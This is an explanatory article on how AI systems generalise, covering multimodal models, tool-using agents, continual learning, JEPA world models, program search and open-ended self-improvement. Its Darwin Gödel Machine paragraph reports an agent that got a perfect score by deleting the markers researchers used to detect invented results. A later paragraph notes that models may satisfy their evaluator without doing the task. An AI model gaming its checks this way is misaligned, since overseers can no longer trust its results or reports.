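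Most unified models do not get practice matched to the test in this way. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 unified models and comparable models that can't generate images on 3,000 questions about pictures. The unified models usually did worse. All seven compared with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that only answers questions, scored 0.2 to 5.7 points below it. Unified models did better on some spatial problems and visual illusions. One unified model, Bagel, scored 2.5 points higher overall than its comparison model, but it was not built from that model, so other differences between the two could be responsible.

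Unified models can also draw a picture partway through a problem and use it to find the answer. On mazes, this raised Bagel's accuracy from 2.1% to 28.1% but lowered that of Ovis-U1, another unified model, from 13.4% to 0.3%. A drawing can help a model keep track of a path, but a wrong drawing misleads it. *What Generation Knows* (2026) adds that generating pictures along the way takes a lot of computation and loses information.

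### A language model that calls on other programs

The second kind of integration leaves the models' weights unchanged. A harness gives a language model a list of tools and instructions for requesting them. When the model writes a request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's prompt, and the model continues.

Suppose a user asks how many chairs in a photograph are within three metres of the camera. The language model could ask one vision model to outline the chairs and another to estimate distances, or ask Vision Banana to do both. It could then write a short program that counts the outlined chairs whose typical distance is less than three metres. If the program crashed, the harness would return the error message and the model could correct the code. The model could also save a note about the error for next time.

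This is easier to change than a single network, because developers can replace the distance model without retraining the others. But the parts can only exchange what fits in a message. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on image-editing requests that required reasoning. They compared a pair of models, in which one wrote an explicit instruction and the other edited the picture, with a single model that did both. All three models began with the same weights and trained on the same examples in different formats. The single model did slightly better on two tests, scoring 18.9 and 68.3 while the pair scored 16.7 and 66.5, but the pair did better on the logical problems in the first test.

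### The case for agents

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that systems of this kind can handle inputs that no amount of adjusting a model would cover. Let Θ be all the settings of the weights that developers could reach in practice from the current ones. The inputs that a model can handle are then

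R(Θ) = {x : some θ in Θ gives an expected loss of at most ε on x}

where ε is the largest acceptable error. Wang and colleagues call the edge of this set the parameter coverage ceiling, and they say that two types of input lie beyond it. One type requires information that is neither in the weights nor in the data available when the model is used, such as yesterday's news or a private document. The other requires exact calculation that no reachable setting of the weights can perform, such as multiplying very long numbers.

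An agent can also handle inputs that its tools make possible, so the set it can reach is

R(agent) = R(Θ) ∪ R(tools)

This set is larger than R(Θ) whenever the tools provide something that the weights can't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this statement is "tautological by design", because it follows from how they define the sets.

They also set a high standard for what counts as an agent. It must have four properties:

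1. Perception: it works out whether an input is unfamiliar, and in what way.
2. Strategy selection: it chooses between different responses, at least one of which changes the model's weights and at least one of which does not.
3. External action: it can use something outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a person.
4. Verification: it checks its output and tries again if the check fails.

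A chatbot that runs a web search before every answer would not qualify, because it neither chooses a strategy nor checks the result. Wang and colleagues accept that many existing systems meet only some of the conditions. They treat these systems' success as partial evidence and predict that later systems will meet more of the conditions.

They concede two of the seven objections they discuss. They accept in part that agents fail in new ways, since a search can return the wrong document and mistakes can build up over several steps. They reply that people can inspect a document or a calculation, whereas a model that answers from its weights gives little sign when it is wrong. They also withdraw their earlier claim that agents can do everything other methods can, because choices made during training, such as what data to include, shape a model in ways that an agent can't reproduce afterwards.

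### Who supplied the missing part?

The argument about missing information is sound, but it is close to the data processing inequality. Using a search engine can add new information, just as questioning more voters can after a poll.

The argument about calculation is weaker. Wang and colleagues only sketch a proof, and they define the set of reachable weights loosely. Quirke and colleagues found a transformer that had learned an exact method for addition, so models can sometimes learn exact arithmetic. A calculator may still be more reliable and need less compute.

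Even where a model's limits are real, a system that gets past them has not always generalised. When an agent multiplies two 20-digit numbers with a calculator, the people who built the calculator supplied the method. The model only had to recognise a multiplication problem and copy the numbers correctly, both of which it could have learned from its training data. The combined system answers correctly outside the range the model could handle alone, but it would be misleading to say that the model has learned to extrapolate.

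An agent that writes its own program is a different case. The designer provides a programming language, which can express almost any method, but the model has to find the right one. More of the credit for a solution belongs to the model when the tool is more general. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver for an ARC-AGI-3 game, and nobody had given it a tool for that maze.

One way to test this is to give agents unfamiliar tools. If an agent can use a tool after reading only its description, its success does not depend on practice with that tool. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents do well on fixed benchmarks but have trouble in real use, where requests and tools keep changing. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents outside familiar environments and found that they fell well short of people without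 special expertise, who completed over 80% of the tasks.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a job takes five steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Now suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and lets the agent try once more. The second attempt also succeeds 95% of the time, so each step now succeeds with probability

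0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

The whole job then succeeds about 94% of the time. Longer jobs benefit more. A 20-step job's chance of success rises from 36% to 79%.

These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent failed because it misunderstood the problem, it may well repeat the mistake, and a checker built from the same model may make it too. Checking, like voting, fails when errors are shared. Checks work best when they rely on something independent of the model, such as running the code or comparing an answer with a trusted database.

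### The same model with and without the extra parts

To measure what a tool or memory contributes, researchers have to remove it and keep everything else the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the model, prompt, tasks, token budget, harness version and scoring method among the things that must not change.

*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) reports such a comparison, using GPT-3.5-turbo on simulated household tasks. All versions used the same harness and basic prompt.

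| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 45.0 |
| Unedited records of earlier successes | 36.0 |
| Lessons from experience, without the checker | 33.9 |
| Full system, including the checker | 58.9 |

Memory alone made the results worse. The full system, which also checks the lessons for logical consistency, scored 25 points higher than the version without the checker. GPT-3.5-turbo is old, and a newer model might be better at ignoring unhelpful records. On ARC-AGI-3, for instance, Astra scored much higher with OpenAI's memory features than with the standard harness.

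Tools can help or hurt too. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) describes an agent that checks facts in large databases. On two collections of facts, its accuracy fell by 11.4 and 13.1 percentage points without Wikipedia and web search, and by about 6 points without memory. In contrast, Wen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 39.0 on their picture questions by itself and 35.4 when it first drew something with an image generator. Its score rose by 2 points on puzzles and games but fell by 9 on spatial problems.

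### What carries over to the next task

Joining parts can therefore give a model fresh information, exact calculation and a chance to correct its mistakes. It is less clear whether this gives the system new concepts it can keep. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which describes a memory method for agents, distinguishes making more attempts at the current task from saving corrections. Both can raise an agent's score, but only saved corrections can help with later tasks.

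A saved note changes what the model reads but not its weights. Notes work well for facts, such as which drawer the knives are in. They can also work for skills, if the agent can write them down as programs. For example, the agent Voyager keeps reusable procedures. If new procedures can call old ones, an agent could become steadily more capable without retraining.

But the model still has to interpret its notes and recognise when they apply. If it can't identify yellow objects, a note that the knives have yellow handles won't help it find them. Example pictures in its prompt might be enough, or it might need more training. The household experiment tested memory within only one set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent can form an idea in one kind of work and use it in another.

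## What changes in how systems learn are proposed?

People can learn a new game in minutes and still know how to play it a year later. Notes and tools let an AI agent keep some of what it finds out, but they don't change how its model learns. Researchers disagree about what would have to change for AI systems to learn as quickly and remember as well as people do.

### How much faster people learn

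Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever says today's models are like the first student, but more extreme.

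Evolution may explain part of the difference. A teenager can learn to drive in about 10 hours, but only because human vision is already so good. Sutskever replies that people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning. The argument is suggestive, but abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as language, could also help with mathematics. Sutskever says he has ideas about what the method is but won't discuss them publicly.

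*PlayTrain* (2026) measures the gap between people and reinforcement learning agents on eight simple video games. For each game, the researchers averaged the scores of 20 people who had played for 100 seconds, then counted how many steps an agent needed to match them. The agent needed 1 million steps on a version of Flappy Bird and 81 million on a platform game called coinrun. Agents never matched the human average on two of the games. If coinrun ran at 60 steps per second, 100 seconds would be 6,000 steps, so the agent would have needed 13,500 times as much practice as the people. But the people already had years of experience with other games and the physical world.

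Language models also bring a lot of earlier experience to a new game, which makes them a fairer comparison. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with 32 people on 12 grid games. Players had to discover the rules, and the objects were unlabelled coloured squares. Each system's score measured how far its number of steps to a first win differed from people's, with 0 as a perfect match. Two reinforcement learning agents, which learned by changing their weights, scored 3.07 and 3.22. The language models, whose weights stayed the same, scored 0.28 to 0.65.

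People still solved more levels (75%) than the best language model, DeepSeek V3.2 (65%). They were also better at using what they had learned. After winning a level once, people typically needed 32 steps to win it again, while the language models needed 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route, including its detours. The comparison is limited because the models received hints about how such games work and the people played against the clock in a brain scanner.

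These results suggest that the gap depends on whether a model learns by changing its weights or from its context. Changing the weights is slow but can have a lasting effect. In-context learning can be about as fast as a person's learning, as GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 also suggests, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends.

### More scale and more varied data

The simplest proposal is to keep the present method but train on more data, and more varied data. Its supporters think that models fail mainly where their training data are sparse, so wider coverage would leave fewer inputs unfamiliar. Variety can also help a network learn a general rule. In the experiments on functions and on coloured shapes, networks did so only after training on enough different tasks or pairings.

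Botos and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B solved 11% of the levels, while the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family solved 55%. Larger models also repeated their first winning route less often. Newer models also did much better on ARC-AGI-3, but the companies have not disclosed enough about their training for anyone to attribute this to scale alone.

Scale is expensive, however. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute C increases:

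loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Using 100 times as much compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. Sutskever expects another hundredfold increase to make a difference without transforming what models can do, and he notes that the supply of pretraining data is finite. But a small fall in loss could still bring a large gain in ability, because small improvements on each step add up over a long task.

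Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, which leads to a deeper objection. Training on a million more tasks may teach a model a million more skills without making it any better at learning the next one. Sutskever suspects that companies make this worse by designing their reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the benchmarks they want to score well on. A model could then do well on the tests and still, in one of his examples, reintroduce an old bug while fixing a new one.

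### Learning that lasts

Another proposal is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release by updating its weights or some other lasting memory. Sutskever supports this, arguing that even a person is not a general intelligence if that means already being able to do every job. People have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go, so he imagines releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that would learn each job by doing it.

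The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what the model learned before. Suppose a tiny network calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It is first trained to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and settles on weights of 1 and 1. It is then trained only to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Because the second number is 0, gradient descent leaves w₂ at 1 and raises w₁ to 3. The network now outputs 4 for the first input, although weights of 3 and −1 would give both answers correctly.

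Developers can prevent this by mixing old examples with the new ones, but the amount of old material keeps growing. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, instead limit which weights can change. They replace part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. When new text arrives, a program gives each slot i a score:

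score = (slot i's share of the lookups) × log((B + 1)/(bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text, 1,000 in the experiments, and bᵢ is how many of those batches use slot i. Suppose two slots each account for 2% of the lookups for a new fact. If all 1,000 ordinary batches use the first slot, its score is 0.02 × log 1, which is 0. If only 9 use the second, its score is 0.02 × log 100.1, or about 0.09. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores, which leaves general-purpose slots unchanged.

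Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts to models with about 1.3 billion parameters, then tested them on unrelated questions. Scores fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With the memory slots, scores fell by only 11%, and the models learned the new facts at least as well. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and also finds little forgetting, though the best way to choose the slots depends on the task.

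Varying the training examples can also help a model retain what it learns. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model 20 invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 if each fact had been repeated in two fixed forms, but 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

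Most of this difference came from how they taught the later facts. Using varied examples for those raised the model's accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. The model had not always lost the facts it could no longer use. When it failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Even so, 46% is a poor result compared with the 91% of questions the original model answered correctly with the fact in its prompt, although the 91% comes from more lenient marking.

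*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a model produces its own training examples. The method builds on *Nested Learning* (2025), which treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different levels. During the first stage of "sleep", training transfers recent knowledge from parts that change quickly to newly activated weights in parts that change slowly. In the second stage, "dreaming", the model generates examples and trains on them.

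One experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage that was no longer in its input. The model scored 31.9% before learning the passage, 33.4% after simple fine-tuning and 48.9% after the full sleep method. Without dreaming, the step that generates examples, it scored 35.7%, so most of the gain depended on those examples. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding about varied examples. SEAL, a 2025 method in which a model writes its own training data, scored 46.7%, only slightly less than the full sleep method.

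No current method handles every kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. One method that rewrites the prompt raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only a method that trains the model to stay close to its earlier version finished at or above the starting score on all three tasks. But methods of this kind had more trouble than reinforcement learning in replacing outdated facts, evidently because they preserved old knowledge too strongly.

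Retention alone also does not address Sutskever's main complaint, because a model could remember everything and still learn slowly. The same paper therefore measures forward transfer, which is how much learning earlier tasks improves a model's performance on a task it has not yet trained on. A person who speaks three languages usually finds a fourth easier to learn, and a continual learner should show the same effect.

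### Predicting in an abstract representation

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the main problem is what models learn to predict. If a camera films a car passing a row of trees, the car's path is fairly predictable but the movement of each leaf isn't. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on leaves. LeCun wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, using a representation that leaves out unpredictable details.

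His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. For a robot, an encoder turns each video frame into a list of numbers zₜ, and a predictor P uses these numbers and the robot's action aₜ to estimate the next list:

loss = ‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖

An encoder that gave every frame the same numbers would make this loss zero but be useless. *RoboJEPA* (2026) guards against this by training the encoder on video first, then freezing it while training the predictor. The encoder's own training needs another safeguard, such as comparing its predictions with the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

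To plan, the robot's program encodes a picture of the goal and tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor. It keeps the sequences whose predicted results are closest to the goal, varies them and tests them again, repeating this process. The robot then performs the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is the best-known example. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video, and its predictor learned from 62 hours of unlabeled robot video. The model could then control robot arms in new places without training on the specific task. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a system that generated pixels took about 4 minutes.

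According to *VJEPA* (2026), LeCun's full proposal also includes predictions at several levels and timescales, so that a system could plan to leave the house before working out how to turn the door handle. With V-JEPA 2, people handled the higher level by supplying the subgoals for longer tasks.

Later tests show that predicting abstractly is not enough by itself, and that much depends on the details of the representation. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects, and succeeded in 86.1% of attempts on a set of robot-arm tasks. V-JEPA 2.1, an update of Meta's model, succeeded in 35.2%, and never when it had to place an object. A better predictor alone raised its success rate to 58.3%.

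Predicting pixels may also not be such a bad way to learn. In the GenCeption experiments, a video generator learned to estimate distances better than a model that had learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, though the two had different training videos. A learned world model doesn't guarantee quick learning either. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tests an agent that learns a world model while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Over the first 1,000 actions, it scored only 0.31 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than an agent that simply explored. The result concerns one design and short runs, but the world model was meant to help the agent learn quickly.

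### Searching for programs

Chollet thinks a network that fits a smooth curve to its data can only approximate a rule, whereas a short program can represent it exactly. A program that doubles every number in a list works for lists of any length, including lengths that never appeared in the examples. He proposes that systems learn by searching for such programs, with a neural network to guide the search.

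The network is necessary because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length. With 50 building blocks, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, programs with six steps. If a network can narrow each step to three plausible choices, only 3⁶ = 729 remain. The network doesn't have to identify the best of these, because the system checks each one by running it on the examples.

*DreamCoder* (2020), an early system of this kind, also enlarges its own language. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve its tasks. In one sleep phase, it looks for pieces that several of these programs share and adds them to its library as new building blocks. In the other sleep phase, it generates programs and uses them to train the network that guides the search. A six-step program shrinks to four steps once a three-step piece of it becomes a single block. With 51 blocks to choose from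 at each step, there are 51⁴, or about 7 million, programs of that length, so even an unguided search becomes about 2,000 times shorter.

Systems that represent a game's rules explicitly can learn about as quickly as people. In *Language and Experience* (2025), a program that builds structured theories of how a game works solved all 10 new games within 10 lives, while the median person solved 9. Botos and colleagues tested a similar program, EMPA, which solved 64% of its levels, compared with 28% for a reinforcement learning agent. EMPA used what it had learned almost as efficiently as people, typically needing 34 steps to win a level again.

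But EMPA's designers gave it a list of the kinds of objects and interactions that such games can contain. It had to find out which ones applied, which is much easier than discovering that objects can push, block or destroy each other. The no-free-lunch argument also applies to programs, because the choice of building blocks is an inductive bias. Many useful concepts may also be impossible to write as short programs. Nobody has written a few lines of code that recognise a cat in a photograph, so a system that reasons with programs still needs a network to identify what it is looking at.

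Language models have made this proposal harder to distinguish from ordinary deep learning. They can write programs in general-purpose languages, so designers don't have to invent a special one, and search loops such as FunSearch test and improve those programs. Language models that reason at length also overtook handwritten program search on Chollet's puzzles. Chollet doesn't think their success refutes the proposal, because he considers some of these models, including o3, to be doing a form of search.

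### Systems that set their own tasks

All the methods so far can work on tasks that people choose. Supporters of open-ended learning think a system will eventually run out of such tasks and has to find new ones for itself.

In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a definition of open-endedness. An observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs, proofs or strategies, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

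- Novel: for any future item T, there is a later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so the output keeps becoming harder to predict from what the observer has studied.
- Learnable: if t′ is greater than t but less than T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T), so studying more of the output makes prediction easier.

A film on a loop fails the first condition, because a viewer who has watched it once can predict the rest. A television showing static fails the second, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next dot. AlphaZero met both during its training, at least until its play stopped improving, because a student watching it would have found new strategies that made sense on further study. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in it.

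David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a related argument in 2025. They think AI has mostly learned from human data, that the best of these data will soon run out, and that an "era of experience" will follow, in which agents learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, instead of people's opinions of an answer. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

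Absolute Zero, introduced by Andrew Zhao and colleagues in 2025, has a language model set its own programming exercises. The model might write a short program and an input, for example, and then try to predict the output. A computer runs the program to check the answer. If the model solves an exercise in a fraction s of its attempts, it earns a reward for having proposed it:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

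The reward for an exercise is 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, and 0 if the model always or never solves it. This keeps the exercises at a level where the model still has something to learn, whereas it can outgrow a fixed list of questions. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics and programming tests by about 10 points, without using any problems written by people. However, "zero" refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and the reward favours difficult exercises whether or not they are useful.

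The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, changes an agent's code instead of its weights. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues kept a collection of coding agents, had some of them rewrite their own code, and tested the new versions on programming problems. The best agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, and the researchers chose the test used to measure improvement. One agent got a perfect score on a side task by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

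A model can also edit its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model did this without any training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But in five of the eight reported sessions the model withdrew its edit, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions, which an open-ended system would require.

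People who study artificial evolution have met similar problems. Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018), in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, describe systems that settle on a few successful forms and stop producing new ones, or that keep producing variations that add little new. They argue that neural networks can avoid this, but only if developers reward variety as well as performance.

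In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) identify comparable risks in language models. The tasks a model sets itself can become narrow, and a model may learn to satisfy its evaluator without doing the task. When the model, its tasks and its evaluator all adapt to one another, scores inside this loop can rise while results on independent tests stay flat or fall. Yang and colleagues treat a system whose parts all improve together, with little continuing human help, as an idealised end point.

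### Where the proposals meet and conflict

The proposals change different parts of the learning process, so different results would count against them.

| Proposal | What it changes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and variety | Data, along with model size and compute | Models trained on many more kinds of task need as many examples as before to learn an unfamiliar one |
| Continual learning | Weights or lasting memory during use | Models that remember everything learn their hundredth task no faster than their first |
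| World models | Representation | With the same data and compute, systems that predict pixels or words plan equally well |
| Program search | Search | Networks without explicit programs apply new rules exactly at any length, or the search works only with building blocks designed for the test |
| Open-ended learning | Goals | Self-set tasks stop leading to better results on independent tests, even with more compute |

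Developers often combine these proposals. The "dreaming" stage of Behrouz and colleagues is a continual learning method in which the model produces its own practice, as in open-ended learning. RoboJEPA keeps LeCun's approach but trains the predictor on far more robot data than V-JEPA 2 used. The ARC-AGI-3 harness that had GPT-5.6 Sol write a simulation of each game combined two proposals, since the simulation is a world model found by program search. Silver and Sutton also want their agents to plan with world models and keep learning throughout their lives.

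Advocates of these changes disagree about what needs fixing. Silver and Sutton would let a system gather enormous amounts of experience, as long as it can do so without people. Chollet and Sutskever consider the need for so much experience to be the defect. AlphaZero, which played millions of games against itself, therefore succeeds by Silver and Sutton's standard but does poorly by Chollet and Sutskever's.

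Researchers also disagree about how much knowledge people should build into a system. EMPA starts with a list of possible interactions and Slot-JEPA divides a scene into objects, and in both cases this built-in knowledge of the problem made learning easier. Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that such knowledge helps at first but that general methods with more computing power eventually overtake methods that rely on it. People who favour scale often cite this essay, although Sutton now thinks that learning from human text is the wrong way to apply its argument.

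LeCun and Chollet agree that predicting the next word is not enough, but they propose nearly opposite replacements. LeCun proposes continuous representations, which suit tasks like predicting how a cup will slide across a table, where a small error usually does little harm. Chollet proposes discrete programs for problems like puzzles in which one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.
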